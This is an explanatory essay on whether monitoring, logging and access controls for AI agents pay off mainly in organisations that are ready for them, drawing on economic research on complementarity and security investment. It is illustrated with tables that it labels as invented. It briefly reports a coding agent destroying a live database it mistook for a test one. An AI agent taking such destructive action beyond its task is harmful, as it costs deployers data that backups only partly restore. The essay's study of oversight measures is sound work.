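# Do AI monitoring and access controls pay off mainly in organisations that are ready for them?

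## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Organisations that use AI agents (programs built on a language model that can run commands, edit files and operate other software) usually put safety measures around them. The common ones are monitoring, logging and access control. These measures cost money and staff time, and they may not protect every organisation equally well. One view is that they pay off mainly in organisations where people already know which AI systems they run, someone answers an alarm, and someone can restore what an agent breaks. Economists have made a similar argument about information technology, which according to *The Extroverted Firm* is most productive in firms that also change who makes decisions. The question concerns the deployer, the organisation that uses an AI model, more than the provider, the company that supplies it.

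### A firm with a coding agent

When a firm's programmers use a coding agent that can reach the company's databases, the agent will do damage now and then. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reported on a Russian security news site that a coding agent had mistaken a live database for a test one and destroyed it, and that backups saved only part of the data.

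Suppose the firm can estimate how much such accidents cost it in an average year. It is considering automatic alerts, which flag odd behaviour by the agent, and a response team to act on the alerts. The table gives the expected yearly loss in thousands of dollars. The numbers in this table and the next are invented.

| | No response team | Response team |
|---|---|---|
| No alerts | 100 | 90 |
| Alerts | 95 | 40 |

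Without the team, alerts save 5, perhaps because a programmer happens to see one in time. With the team, they save 50, because the loss falls from 90 to 40. Alerts and the team are therefore complements, meaning that having more of one raises the gain from the other. The team likewise saves more with alerts (55) than without them (10).

Now suppose the firm considers a different measure, blocking the agent from writing to live data, and that the relevant kind of readiness is having tested backups.

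| | No tested backups | Tested backups |
|---|---|---|
| No block on writing | 100 | 40 |
| Block on writing | 50 | 20 |

The block saves 50 in the firm without backups but only 20 in the firm with them, because backups have already removed much of the loss that the block would have prevented. The block and backups are substitutes, meaning that having more of one lowers the gain from the other.

The general condition compares two differences. Let $L(m, r)$ be the expected loss, where $m$ is 1 if the firm has the measure and 0 if not, and $r$ is 1 if it is ready and 0 if not. Measure and readiness are complements when

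$$L(0,1) - L(1,1) > L(0,0) - L(1,0).$$

The left side is the gain from the measure with readiness, and the right side is the gain without it. For alerts, the inequality is 50 > 5, which is true. For the block, it is 20 > 50, which is false. The block gains less with readiness, so the two are substitutes. If both inputs vary smoothly, the condition is that the cross-derivative of the benefit $B = -L$ is positive, $\partial^2 B / \partial m \, \partial r > 0$, so a little more readiness raises the gain from a little more of the measure. *Complementarities and Systems* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1994) gives a definition that doesn't require smoothness, which suits choices that a firm either makes or doesn't.

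The return on a safety measure is the expected loss it prevents minus its cost. If alerts cost 20 a year and the team costs 30, alerts alone lose the firm 15 and the team alone loses it 20. Together they cost 50 and save 60, leaving the firm 10 better off. A manager who tried either one first would probably give up. Milgrom and Roberts use this complementarity to explain why Western firms that copied single features of Japanese management were often disappointed. When measures are substitutes, the better-prepared firm may be right to skip one. For example, a write block that costs 30 returns 20 to a firm without backups but loses 10 for a firm that has them. In a formal model of firms that misjudge how their activities interact, Siggelkow (2002) found mistakes about complements more costly than mistakes about substitutes.

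### Absolute and relative reductions

The write block halves the expected loss in both firms, from 100 to 50 in the firm without backups and from 40 to 20 in the firm with them. It saves the firm without backups two and a half times as much money, though a buyer who saw only the 50% figure might conclude that readiness makes no difference. The savings differ because the firms have different baseline risk, the expected loss before a firm adds the measure. A larger percentage reduction can even save less money. If the block cut the loss in the firm with backups from 40 to 16, the reduction would be 60%, but that firm would save only 24, compared with 50 for the firm without backups.

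Epidemiologists have argued for decades over whether to measure interaction on an absolute or a relative scale. In *A Tutorial on Interaction*, VanderWeele and Knol (2014) imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in people with one genotype and from 4% to 10% in people with another. The ratio is the same in both groups, but 100 doses would cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. The absolute difference is therefore the better guide to where a scarce treatment should go. They also show that if two factors both affect an outcome, they must interact on at least one of the two scales. Saying that controls and readiness "interact" is therefore not very informative unless the scale is specified.

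The return on a measure is the loss it prevents, so complements and substitutes here always refer to absolute reductions in loss. Percentage reductions are still useful for showing whether a measure's effectiveness has changed. Alerts cut the loss by 5% without a team and by about 56% with one, so the team changes how well the alerts work. The block prevents the same percentage of the loss with or without backups, but backups leave less loss for it to prevent.

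Nova, Fazia and Bernardinelli (2024), in *Assessing Additive Interactions between Protective Factors*, express the comparison as a single number for each pair of protective measures. They take the saving from both measures together, subtract the two separate savings, and divide by the loss with neither in place. The result is 0.45 for alerts and the response team, and −0.30 for the write block and backups. Their medical example shows how hard this number is to estimate. Across seven trials with 27,020 participants, statins and blood-pressure drugs together reduced the risk of a major cardiovascular event by 0.4 percentage points more than the sum of their separate effects, but even with that many participants the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

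### What the measures do to an agent

Logging records what the agent did. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for grading released agents, requires that someone can identify each run and inspect its calls to the model and to tools afterwards. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) adds the agent's reasoning steps and observations, all in searchable form. Because a log can't stop harm as it happens, its value depends on people later using it to find out what went wrong and change something.

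Monitoring tracks the agent's behaviour and raises a signal when that behaviour departs from what people expected. Naik and colleagues' definition requires the signal to arrive in time to act on it. A person or an automatic rule written beforehand has to take the action, because monitoring only provides the signal.

Access control limits what the agent can reach and do, and it works even when nobody is monitoring the agent. Its usual standard is least privilege, which means giving a person or system only the access its task requires. Singapore's government framework for agents recommends least privilege for an agent's tools and limits on writing to databases, according to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*. Access control reduces authority exposure, which is the data access, system reach and rights to act that an agent has been given. It can also provide containment, which limits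 how far damage spreads after something goes wrong.

These differences suggest an explanation for the results in the two tables. Alerts and a response team are close to a chain, in which a measure prevents harm only if a later step also works. A write block and backups are closer to independent layers, each of which can limit the harm by itself.

### What readiness consists of

Deployment readiness means the staff, procedures, system inventories, ownership and response capacity that surround an AI system in the organisation using it. That is a lot to put under one word, and it helps to split it up:

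- A named owner for each system. *AI Application Operations* (2026) warns that when a system is retrained or rolled back automatically and has no clear owner, it becomes hard to trace who is responsible for the change.
- An inventory of the AI systems in use and the permissions each one holds.
- Staff who review alerts, with the time and knowledge to judge them.
- The power to stop a system, held by someone who is actually on duty.
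- A rehearsed response, so that people know which credentials to revoke and whom to call.
- Recovery, such as backups that someone has restored at least once as a test.

Some of these appear in the framework that *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) draws from two projects in a large public education system. One tool screened young pupils' body measurements from photographs, and the other looked for signs of learning difficulty in recordings of speech. Both worked well enough technically but stalled because of approvals, data sharing and a shortage of people to whom schools could refer children. The framework's indicators of readiness include qualified reviewers and clear authority to override the system. Legara, Jose and Martinez warn that human review can become nominal without these. They judge readiness for one system at one scale of use, because a ministry can be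 ready for AI in general and still lack the staff that one tool needs. They choose not to express readiness as a score.

Another reason to keep the parts of readiness separate is that a single figure could average two opposite effects and show no effect. A write block is a substitute for backups, but it may well be a complement to an inventory, since a firm can only protect the databases it knows it has. Porter and Siggelkow (2008), in *Contextuality Within Activity Systems and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage*, make the general point that how two practices interact can depend on a firm's other choices.

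Single figures are nevertheless popular, and *The Deployment Wall* (Costa, 2026) proposes one for companies choosing an AI platform. The "wall" is a series of six stages between picking a model and getting business value from it. The accompanying Seam Index scores a platform on six sources of friction: data, identity and access, security and compliance, governance, change management, and cost. Each gets 0 if the buyer must build the solution, 1 if the platform helps, and 2 if the platform supplies it ready-made, for a total between 0 and 12. A group from several departments assigns the scores and must cite a document for each. For identity and access, a 2 requires documented single sign-on and role-based access that connect to the company's existing login system. In a worked example, an insurer compares a platform that fits its existing software, which scores 10, with one that hosts a stronger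 model but must be integrated from scratch, which scores 2.

The index is fairly typical of how people now measure readiness, but it suits this question badly. It scores the platform, so two companies with very different staff could both score 10. It is also aimed at business value, and an AI project can reach production and make money while remaining unsafe. The bigger problem is that the governance score already counts monitoring and logging, and the identity score counts access control. Anyone who used the index to test whether controls work better in ready organisations would be counting those same controls as part of readiness. Costa presents the framework as conceptual and unvalidated, with propositions for others to test.

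*The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) recommends scoring each part of readiness separately because an average may hide a serious weakness. A total can hide one too, since a platform could score 10 on the Seam Index with a zero for governance. It is also unclear whether two assessors would reach the same total. Naik and colleagues found that none of the maturity, readiness and governance models for agents they examined includes data on agreement about the levels assigned. When they tested their own scheme, 27 of 30 levels stayed the same when the same evidence was judged again, but only 11 of 22 did when the judges saw different evidence.

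### Three claims in one question

"Do controls pay off mainly in ready organisations?" can mean at least three things:

1. The return on a control rises with readiness.
2. Most of the total benefit from controls falls to ready organisations.
3. Controls bring no benefit without readiness.

Only the first is a claim about complements. The claim about total benefit also depends on how many organisations are ready. Suppose 100 firms install alerts, with the savings from the first table, and only five have a response team. Those five save 250 in total and the other 95 save 475, so most of the benefit goes to unready firms even though each ready firm gains ten times as much. With the write block, ready firms can collect most of the benefit even though each gains less than an unready firm. If 80 of 100 firms have tested backups, those 80 save 1,600 in total and the other 20 save 1,000.

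The claim of no benefit is the strongest of the three. If it were true, and controls did help ready organisations, the other two would follow. It is false in both tables, but only narrowly in the first, where alerts without a team save 5. Those alerts cost 20, so they are still a bad purchase, and people who call such a control useless may mean only that it costs more than it saves.

All three claims go beyond the observation that mature organisations have fewer accidents. *The CASE Framework* (2026) describes a maturity model for governing agents, and its simulations link higher maturity to fewer risk incidents. Both invented tables show the same link, with ready organisations having lower losses on every row whether the control is a complement or a substitute. Telling complements from substitutes requires loss data from organisations with the control, readiness, both or neither. Those with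 only one of the two may be scarce. When firms adopt practices in clusters, it is difficult to estimate what any one practice contributes, a problem that the economists Susan Athey and Scott Stern treated and Klein (2007) describes in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*. For example, a firm that pays for a response team has probably bought alerts as well.

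## The case that controls need a mature organisation

Those who think controls pay off mainly in mature organisations can draw on more than thirty years of research into factories, offices and computers. The economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts began this research in 1990 with a model of modern manufacturing. Factories were moving from long runs of one product to short runs of many, and they tended to change their machines, stocks, product lines and working methods at about the same time. Milgrom and Roberts argued that each change made the others more profitable. A machine that switches quickly between products is worth more to a firm that makes small batches, and small batches are worth more to a firm that sells many varieties. They returned to the subject in 1995 to discuss how strategy and structure fit together, and *Complementarity in Organizations* (Brynjolfsson and Milgrom, 2012)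 is a chapter on it in a handbook of organisational economics.

If AI controls resemble those machines, a firm that buys monitoring and changes nothing else should expect little from it.

### Supermodularity

The mathematical property behind the argument is supermodularity. Let $f(x)$ be the payoff from a list of choices $x$, each of which a firm can set higher or lower. For two lists $x$ and $y$, write $x \vee y$ for the list that takes the higher setting of every choice and $x \wedge y$ for the list that takes the lower one. The payoff is supermodular when, for every $x$ and $y$,

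$$f(x \vee y) + f(x \wedge y) \ge f(x) + f(y).$$

For the firm with a coding agent, let $x$ be "alerts only" and $y$ be "response team only". Then $x \vee y$ is both and $x \wedge y$ is neither. The payoffs are the losses with a minus sign, so the left side is −40 − 100 = −140 and the right side is −95 − 90 = −185. The inequality holds. It restates the condition for complements, which is that doing everything at once gains at least as much as the separate gains added together.

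With more than two choices, the inequality has to hold for every pair, whatever the firm does about the rest. A single pair of substitutes, such as the write block and tested backups, is enough to break it, so a whole security programme may not be supermodular even if some parts of it are.

Supermodularity explains why firms adopt practices in clusters. Suppose alerts cost 35 a year and the response team costs 30. Together they save 60 and cost 65, so the firm buys neither. If the price of alerts then falls to 20, buying both leaves the firm 10 better off, so it also hires a team, even though the team costs the same as before. Among many such firms, plenty would have both, plenty would have neither, and few would have only one.

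It also explains why firms get stuck. Even at the lower price, alerts or a team alone would lose this firm money, so it will never reach the better arrangement by trying one thing at a time. Ennen and Richter (2009), in *The Whole Is More Than the Sum of Its Parts*, a review of research on complementarity, contrast this with traditional microeconomics, in which a firm can find its best arrangement through small adjustments. Porter and Siggelkow picture a landscape with several hills, where a firm at the top of a low hill must either go down before climbing a higher one or jump to it. Likewise, if a firm with both alerts and a team dismisses the team to save 30, it goes from 10 ahead to 15 behind.

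A complementary change can still pay off on its own if its price is low enough. If alerts cost 2 a year, they would be worth buying even without a team, since they save 5.

Sometimes two practices are complements only when a third is present. Porter and Siggelkow give the example of a clothing chain whose shops order stock once a week. Daily deliveries are of little use to it unless the shops also order daily. But daily ordering makes sense only if the shops know what they sold that day, which requires tills that record sales as they happen. Without those tills, more frequent orders and deliveries don't reinforce each other. Similarly, alerts and a response team could fail to reinforce each other in a firm with no inventory of its AI systems, because the team wouldn't know which system to stop.

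### Computers, teams and skilled workers

Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt ran one of the main tests of these ideas, using data on computers. They surveyed senior personnel managers at about 400 large US firms in 1995 and 1996 and matched the answers to records of the firms' computer equipment from 1987 to 1994. They expected firms to benefit most from computers if they also had skilled workers and had delegated decisions to teams.

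One of their examples comes from billing departments. Early billing software sent customers bills for $0.00, which most clerks would have known not to do. A company could improve the software or let a clerk override it when it made such a mistake. The clerk with an override is an organisational complement to the computer, and looks a lot like human oversight of an AI agent. (The two fixes are closer to substitutes for each other, since better software leaves the clerk less to catch.) They also thought monitoring helps managers delegate, because a manager can leave more decisions to a worker or team if a computer reports quickly on how they are doing.

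To measure the effect on output, they split the firms at the median on each input and compared firms with similar amounts of labour and capital. For each pair of inputs, the table gives approximate productivity relative to firms that were low on both. "Teamwork" is their index of team-based work and delegated decisions.

| Pair of inputs | Only the first high | Only the second high | Both high |
|---|---|---|---|
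| Computers and skills | −3.2% | −2.9% | +4.2% |
| Computers and teamwork | +0.2% | +0.4% | +6.6% |
| Skills and teamwork | −5.2% | −4.8% | +3.7% |

Having more computers went with a productivity difference of 0.2% in firms with little teamwork and about 6 percentage points in firms with a lot of it. Firms with only computers or only skills did worse than firms with neither, which would support the case for readiness even more strongly, but both differences are small compared with their margins of error. The evidence that a mismatch does harm is firmer for skills and teamwork, where both estimates are more than two standard errors below zero.

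The pattern of adoption also fits, as the "high computers, high skills" group was more than twice as large as the "high computers, low skills" group. But the researchers observed teamwork only once, at the end of the period, so they couldn't tell whether a firm had reorganised before or after it bought its computers.

In *Americans Do IT Better* (2012), Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that US multinationals operating in Europe got more productivity out of information technology than other multinationals there did. Establishments also got more out of it after US firms took them over, but not after other foreign firms did. They attributed most of the US advantage to tougher management of people, in areas such as promotion, rewards and dismissal. The takeovers are useful evidence because the same establishment gets new managers while much else about it stays the same.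 But the evidence is weaker than an experiment would provide, because buyers choose their targets.

### When one of the complements is monitoring

*Testing Three-Way Complementarities* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2009), the study closest to AI safety, followed 90 firms from 1995 to 2006 and examined their use of human capital management software, performance pay and employee monitoring. Firms that combined all three had a disproportionately large productivity premium, while the software had little benefit on its own. *Three-Way Complementarities* (Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu, 2012) extended the work to 189 firms and used the term "HR analytics" where the earlier version used "monitoring".

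Monitoring and performance pay plausibly go together because an employer can't pay for performance without measuring it, and the measurements change little if nobody's pay or job depends on them. The employer uses the information from monitoring to set pay, much as a response team acts on alerts.

*Complementary HR and HCM Practices Drive Productivity Better*, Aral's summary for his business school, reports that firms that adopted the software alone gained 6% in productivity, while firms that adopted it together with analytics and performance pay gained 16%. These two figures alone can't establish complementarity, because analytics and performance pay might have added the other ten points without the software. The test is how much the software adds in firms that already have the other two. The 2012 paper addresses this by estimating the interactions, and it found that all three together brought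 disproportionately greater benefits than any pair.

The 6% counts against the claim that controls do nothing in an unready organisation, but it is consistent with the weaker claim that their return rises with readiness.

Aral and colleagues also checked whether successful firms simply buy more software. A firm may buy such a system years before using it. Productivity rose when the systems went live but not when firms bought them, which is hard to explain if productive firms were just spending their profits.

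In the 2009 version, Aral and colleagues separated two effects of performance pay, which can make people work harder and can attract better people. The second effect accounted for all of the complementarity. The parallel with AI is weaker here because AI agents don't choose jobs based on pay. A deployer could still use monitoring records to decide which agents to keep, so part of the mechanism might carry over, but the study can't show how much.

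### The productivity J-curve

If complements matter so much, a firm that has bought a new technology but not yet made the changes needed to use it well should look less productive for a while. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. The firm has to redesign jobs, retrain people and sort out its data. The wages for this work count as an input, but statistics mostly don't count a redesigned job or a trained worker as output. Measured productivity therefore falls at first and rises later, when the firm benefits from these changes.

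Suppose 100 employees produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year rewriting procedures. Output falls to 90 units, and measured output per worker falls by 10%. If the new procedures then allow the 100 employees to produce 115 units a year, measured productivity ends 15% above where it started. The firm also produced the procedures during the first year, but measured output did not include them. This uncounted investment can be large, and Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt thought that firms probably spent substantially more on the whole cluster of changes than on the computers.

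A drop in productivity after adopting AI may be the low point of a J-curve, with gains to follow, or it may mean the money was wasted. A manager can tell which only from later data.

In 2025, Kristina McElheran and co-authors applied the J-curve to American manufacturers and found a productivity loss of 2% after firms adopted AI, according to Zeng, Wang and Sun (2025) in *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity*. Zeng and colleagues studied more than 3,000 listed Chinese firms between 2016 and 2022, before coding agents came into use. They scored each firm's AI capability on how often its annual reports mention AI, the value of its AI-related assets, and the share of its job advertisements that ask for AI skills. They also scored each firm's "domain AI readiness" from 0 to 1. This score measures how far AI has spread into the firm's technical fields, based on how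 often patents in those fields also belong to an AI category.

Their main regression has the form

$$\text{productivity next year} = \beta_1 A + \beta_2 R + \beta_3 (A \times R) + \text{controls},$$

where $A$ is AI capability and $R$ is readiness. The effect of one more point of capability is $\beta_1 + \beta_3 R$, so a positive $\beta_3$ means that the two are complements. For revenue per employee, $\beta_1$ is −0.030 and $\beta_3$ is 0.027. In a field with no readiness, an extra point of capability therefore goes with about 3% less revenue per employee.

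In a field with the maximum readiness score, AI is associated with almost no change in revenue per employee, although Zeng and colleagues write that its overall effect is positive in fields with high readiness. The association with total factor productivity, which compares output with all inputs together, is still negative at full readiness, at about −1.4%. An estimate that uses only the part of readiness coming from technical progress outside the firm shows a small gain in revenue per employee, of about 0.5%. Capability and readiness are complements in all of these estimates, but in most of them readiness mainly reduces a loss, so a positive interaction alone does not justify spending on AI or AI controls.

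Another problem with using this study to argue for organisational maturity is that the readiness it measures belongs to a technical field, which no firm can change much alone. When Zeng and colleagues isolated the part of readiness that came from firms moving into new fields, they found no significant interaction. They advise firms in unready fields to wait. A defender of mature controls could similarly advise an organisation to wait until it can handle agents before deploying them, though the study has no data on whether anyone answers alerts.

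Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Position*, argue that adopting AI doesn't guarantee higher productivity because results depend on five things: who reports to whom, how capable people are without AI, how quickly they learn to use it, whether the organisation can adjust its goals, and whether people have reasons to use AI fairly. To encourage fair use, they want strong incentives together with monitoring that detects misuse, again pairing information with consequences.

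Cho and colleagues put part of this into a formula, $\Omega = \omega_C \cdot \omega_I$. Here $\omega_C$ is how well the organisation's structure lets AI experts be useful, $\omega_I$ is how well incentives are aligned, and both lie between 0 and 1. Because the formula multiplies them, an organisation that scores zero on either gets nothing from its AI expertise. This would support the strongest claim about readiness, that there is no benefit without it. But Cho and colleagues assume the multiplication rather than estimating it from data.

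Some of the evidence they cite points the other way. In a field experiment with customer support agents, AI raised productivity by 15% on average and by about 36% for novices, but did little for the most experienced agents, so it acted as a substitute for experience. In another experiment, management consultants who used AI on a task beyond its abilities were 19 percentage points less likely to be accurate. Cho and colleagues conclude that capable people gain less from AI where it is reliable and more where it isn't, because they can recognise its mistakes. The defender would say that the unreliable cases are the ones that matter for safety.

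### How economists test for complements

Zeng and colleagues used the two standard tests of whether practices are complements. The joint adoption test checks whether firms that have more of one practice tend to have more of the other. The performance test checks for an interaction, meaning that the gain from one practice is larger where the other is present.

The adoption test and the performance test work best in opposite conditions. If every manager understood the complementarity and acted on it at once, firms would clearly adopt the practices together, but no mismatched firms would be left to compare on performance. If managers chose at random, the performance test could compare every combination, but the practices would show no tendency to go together. Bresnahan, Brynjolfsson and Hitt assumed that managers do better than chance but still make mistakes, so both tests should find some evidence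 of complementarity.

Susan Athey and Scott Stern objected that differences between firms which the researcher can't observe may produce the same patterns. For example, joint adoption may occur because a cautious manager buys alerts and hires a response team, even if neither makes the other more useful. Unobserved differences can also skew the performance test in either direction, as the invented losses below show.

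| | Neither | Alerts only | Team only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No complementarity, true losses | 100 | 90 | 90 | 80 |
| Firms with both also have careful engineers | 100 | 90 | 90 | 50 |
| Complementarity, true losses | 100 | 95 | 90 | 40 |
| Firms with both also face more dangerous work | 100 | 95 | 90 | 85 |

In the first row, alerts save 10 with or without a team. In the second row, firms that buy both also employ careful engineers, who prevent another 30 of losses. A researcher who doesn't know about the engineers will calculate that alerts save 40 with a team and 10 without, and will report a complementarity that isn't there. The last two rows show the opposite error. Alerts actually save 50 with a team and 5 without. But if firms buy both because their agents handle more dangerous work, which adds 45 to their losses, the measured saving is 5 in both cases and the researcher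 misses the complementarity. The second error seems especially likely with safety measures, since people often buy them because they expect trouble.

Defenders of the productivity studies can partly answer this objection by pointing out that firms with neither computers nor skilled people did better than firms with only one. An unobserved advantage such as spare cash wouldn't easily explain that, though it could make a firm buy computers, hire skilled people and be productive all at once. Zeng and colleagues add that a bias can imitate complementarity only if it arises just when the two inputs are combined. This rules out many simple explanations, but the careful engineers described above would create exactly this kind of bias.

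As Klein describes it, Athey and Stern's remedy is to use a separate instrument for each practice and to estimate adoption and its effect on productivity jointly. An instrument is something that makes a firm more likely to adopt a practice but has no other connection to its performance. Examples might be a software supplier's discount in some regions for alerts, and a local surplus of security staff for a response team. Researchers could then compare firms whose combinations of practices differ for reasons unrelated to their engineers or their risks.

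Zeng and colleagues used the number of AI-promoting policies in a firm's province as an instrument for its AI capability. They got coefficients 10 to 20 times larger than the ordinary estimates and concluded that the ordinary estimates were too low. A gap that wide could also mean that the instrument predicts capability too weakly to be reliable. Their test statistic for instrument strength is a little over 8, below the usual rule of thumb of 10.

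Ennen and Richter reviewed research on complementarity, and Foss (2010), in *Ennen and Richter on Complementarity*, called their review probably the first stocktaking of this literature. They collected 1,413 papers, mostly from leading journals between 1988 and 2008, of which 73 were empirical studies of how two or more factors combine to produce a result. In 44 of these, researchers tested interactions between a few specific factors, and the results were mixed, particularly for organisational practices. In the other 29, researchers compared whole systems of practices and nearly always found that organisations with the full system did better.

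Ennen and Richter concluded that complementarity is a property of systems, and that researchers who don't find it in a pair of factors may have missed other relevant ones. They may be right, but this makes the theory difficult to refute, because anyone can attribute a negative result to an unmeasured factor. The system studies are also weaker evidence than they look because, as Milgrom and Roberts pointed out in 1990, firms with all the complements would outperform firms with none even if every practice helped independently. None of the 73 studies was an experiment, and only one covered organisations outside business (Israeli local authorities), so there is very little evidence for applying the theory to a hospital or a ministry.

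### From output to safety

All of this concerns output, but safety measures exist to prevent losses. A defender of this view would connect the two by arguing that an alert is information, which has value only when it changes what someone does. An alert prevents nothing if the firm would have done the same thing without it, either because nobody was there to act or because someone was going to check anyway.

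A simple model makes the argument precise. Suppose that incidents with an AI agent would cost a firm $H$ a year, that alerts flag a share $d$ of this harm in time, and that people act effectively on a share $r$ of what the alerts flag. The saving is

$$S = H \, d \, r.$$

The cross-derivative $\partial^2 S / \partial d \, \partial r$ is $H$, which is positive, so detection and response are always complements in this model. Take $H = 100$ and $d = 0.8$. A firm that acts on one flag in twenty saves 4, and a firm that acts on three in four saves 60. Upgrading to a detector with $d = 0.9$ is worth 0.5 to the first firm and 7.5 to the second. So the unready firm gains less from alerts and has less reason to pay for a better detector.

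The model leaves out false alarms, and including them would strengthen the defender's case. Somebody has to check whether each alert is real. Herbert Simon argued in 1973 that organisations are short of the capacity to attend to information, not of information itself. If a firm has nobody to spare, its programmers either check alerts in time they needed for other work or stop reading them altogether.

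On this view, a firm has to be ready even when its response is automatic. Someone has to write the rule that shuts an agent down when an alert fires, and that person has to know which jobs the firm can safely interrupt. Likewise, someone has to read the logs.

The defender can also appeal to the J-curve. When a firm starts monitoring its agents, it will find incidents it used to miss, so the recorded number rises. A manager who judges the programme by that number may cancel it just as staff are learning what normal behaviour looks like. If monitoring and response are complements, the firm should introduce them together and give them time to work, which is easier for an organisation that has managed such changes before.

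Access control is the hardest case for this position, because a block on writing to live data works even when nobody is on duty. Its defenders reply that someone still has to put the block in the right place. To apply least privilege, a firm has to know the agent's task, which systems it touches and who may approve an exception. Firms that don't know this tend to grant too much access, so the control does little, or too little, so staff find ways around it. The coding agent in Antipov's report mistook a live database for a test one. A firm whose own inventory contained the same mistake would have put the block on the wrong database.

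## The case that basic controls help weak organisations most

One argument holds that basic controls do the most good in organisations that have little else to protect them, and that telling those organisations to mature first leaves them exposed in the meantime. For example, a block on writing to live data works even when nobody is on duty, so it may be most useful to a firm that never has staff on duty. The argument assumes that the first safeguards reduce expected loss more than later ones, and that some safeguards require very little support from the organisation.

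### Diminishing returns

Suppose accidents with an agent would cost a firm 100 a year, and the firm can buy three safeguards that each stop half the harm that reaches them. The first saves 50 a year, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The same product at the same price therefore saves 50 for a firm with no safeguards but only 12.5 for a firm that already has two. Existing protection substitutes for new protection, as backups did for the write block.

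This comparison assumes that both firms have the same amount at stake, which often isn't true. A village charity that uses an agent to draft its newsletter may have no safeguards and still have less to lose than a well-protected bank.

### The Gordon and Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) sets out the standard model of how much to spend on security. A firm wants to protect one set of information, such as a customer list. An attack comes with probability $t$ and costs the firm $\lambda$ if it succeeds. The vulnerability $v$ is the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing more on security. The expected loss is then $vL$, where $L = t\lambda$.

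Spending $z$ lowers the chance of success from $v$ to $S(z,v)$, quickly at first and then more slowly. The net benefit is

$$[v - S(z,v)]\,L - z,$$

and the firm should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss:

$$-\frac{\partial S}{\partial z}\,L = 1.$$

Finding the optimum requires a formula for $S$. Gordon and Loeb analyse two, and the simplest version of the first is $S = v/(\alpha z + 1)$, where $\alpha$ measures how productive the spending is. With this formula, the optimum is where $\alpha z + 1 = \sqrt{\alpha v L}$.

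Suppose an attack is 80% likely and would cost a firm 500 if it succeeded (amounts are in thousands of dollars), so that $L$ is 400. Half of attacks succeed, and $\alpha$ is 0.01. Then $\alpha v L = 2$, and the best amount to spend on security is $(\sqrt{2} - 1)/0.01$, or about 41. This spending lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from 50% to about 35% and the expected loss from 200 to about 141, so the firm gains about 17 after paying for the security.

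The firm in this example spends about 21% of its expected loss. Gordon and Loeb prove that, for both formulas, the best amount to spend is never more than about 37% of the expected loss.

Their second formula, $S = v^{\alpha z + 1}$, gives a very different result for weak organisations. The table shows how much expected loss the firm prevents by spending 40, with $L$ and $\alpha$ as before.

| Vulnerability | Expected loss before spending | Loss prevented, first formula | Loss prevented, second formula |
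|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 11 | 24 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 57 | 48 |
| 0.9 | 360 | 103 | 15 |

Under the first formula, the most vulnerable firm gains most, as expected from diminishing returns. Under the second, the same money prevents only 15 in losses at the most vulnerable firm, which is less than it costs. With these values, the best amount to spend under the second formula is zero once vulnerability passes about 0.7. This is why Gordon and Loeb caution that the most vulnerable assets aren't always the best ones to protect, and that a firm may do better to concentrate on assets of medium vulnerability.

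Their example is a company trying to sell a division when the news is already close to public. So many employees and business contacts could leak it that watching a few of them achieves little. An agent presents a similar problem if it can reach the same customer records through a database, a shared folder and somebody's mailbox. Blocking the database alone prevents little if the agent can still use the other two. The three blocks are therefore complements, even though each works without anyone watching.

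Gordon and Loeb chose both formulas partly for their simplicity, so we can't tell from the model which one describes real organisations. The model also leaves out the weakest organisations. The 37% limit assumes that the firm already has some security staff and access controls, so that new spending brings no fixed cost. If a firm has to hire its first security employee before anything else works, the fixed cost may be high enough that the best investment is zero. The case for weak organisations therefore looks strongest for controls that cost almost nothing to start using.

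### A second check at login

Multifactor authentication is a control of this kind, and it works without anyone having to read an alert. It requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code on the user's phone, so a stolen password alone is not enough to open the account.

Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023), in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, studied accounts that organisations hold with Microsoft. They began with accounts that showed suspicious activity between April and September 2022, for which specialists had read the logs and decided whether an intruder had got in. They then used random samples of all accounts to scale up the count. They estimated that intruders got into 1.0071% of accounts without multifactor authentication and 0.0079% of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.2%, or about 100 fewer compromised accounts in every 10,000.

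All six researchers worked for Microsoft, which sells the login system, and they did not adjust for who turns the check on. In an organisation, that is usually an administrator, and one who requires a second proof of identity probably also closes old accounts and forbids weak passwords. Those other measures may account for some of the 99.2%.

Another test in the same paper avoids much of this problem, because an administrator's other good habits matter much less once an attacker has the right password. Meyer and colleagues found 7,861 accounts that had the second check and whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use. The check stopped 98.6% of these attacks. Neither test compares well-run organisations with badly run ones, but if badly run ones lose more passwords, stopping the same share of attacks would protect more of their accounts.

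Controls that are on by default provide better evidence about weak organisations because the provider makes the choice. Google's *Making you safer with 2SV* reports that the company automatically enrolled more than 150 million people in two-step verification and saw a 50% decrease in compromised accounts. This may be closer to the effect on people who wouldn't have chosen it, although other changes over the same period could explain some of the drop.

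Microsoft has a similar policy for organisations. In October 2019 it began turning on security defaults, a package that includes multifactor authentication, for every new tenant (each customer organisation's separate space) unless an administrator decides otherwise. Practical 365's *Need for Protection (and Good Security Defaults) Evident in the Cloud* gives Microsoft's figure that the 30 million tenants on these defaults had 80% less compromise than tenants overall. Weinert, who worked on identity security at Microsoft, explained when the company introduced the defaults that customers can't combine them with their own access policies. Tenants on the defaults therefore don't run such policies, and many probably have nobody who could write one. They still did better than tenants overall, which include organisations with specialist staff.

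This is probably the best evidence for the position, but its obvious weakness is that tenants on the defaults may be newer and smaller than average and attract fewer attacks. The overall population also included older customers with neither the defaults nor their own policies. Microsoft extended the defaults to this group in 2022 (Weinert, 2022, *Raising the Baseline Security for all Organizations in the World*).

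Customers also seem content to keep the defaults on. Microsoft reports that it turned them on for 20 million customers with free tenants and that 94% keep them on.

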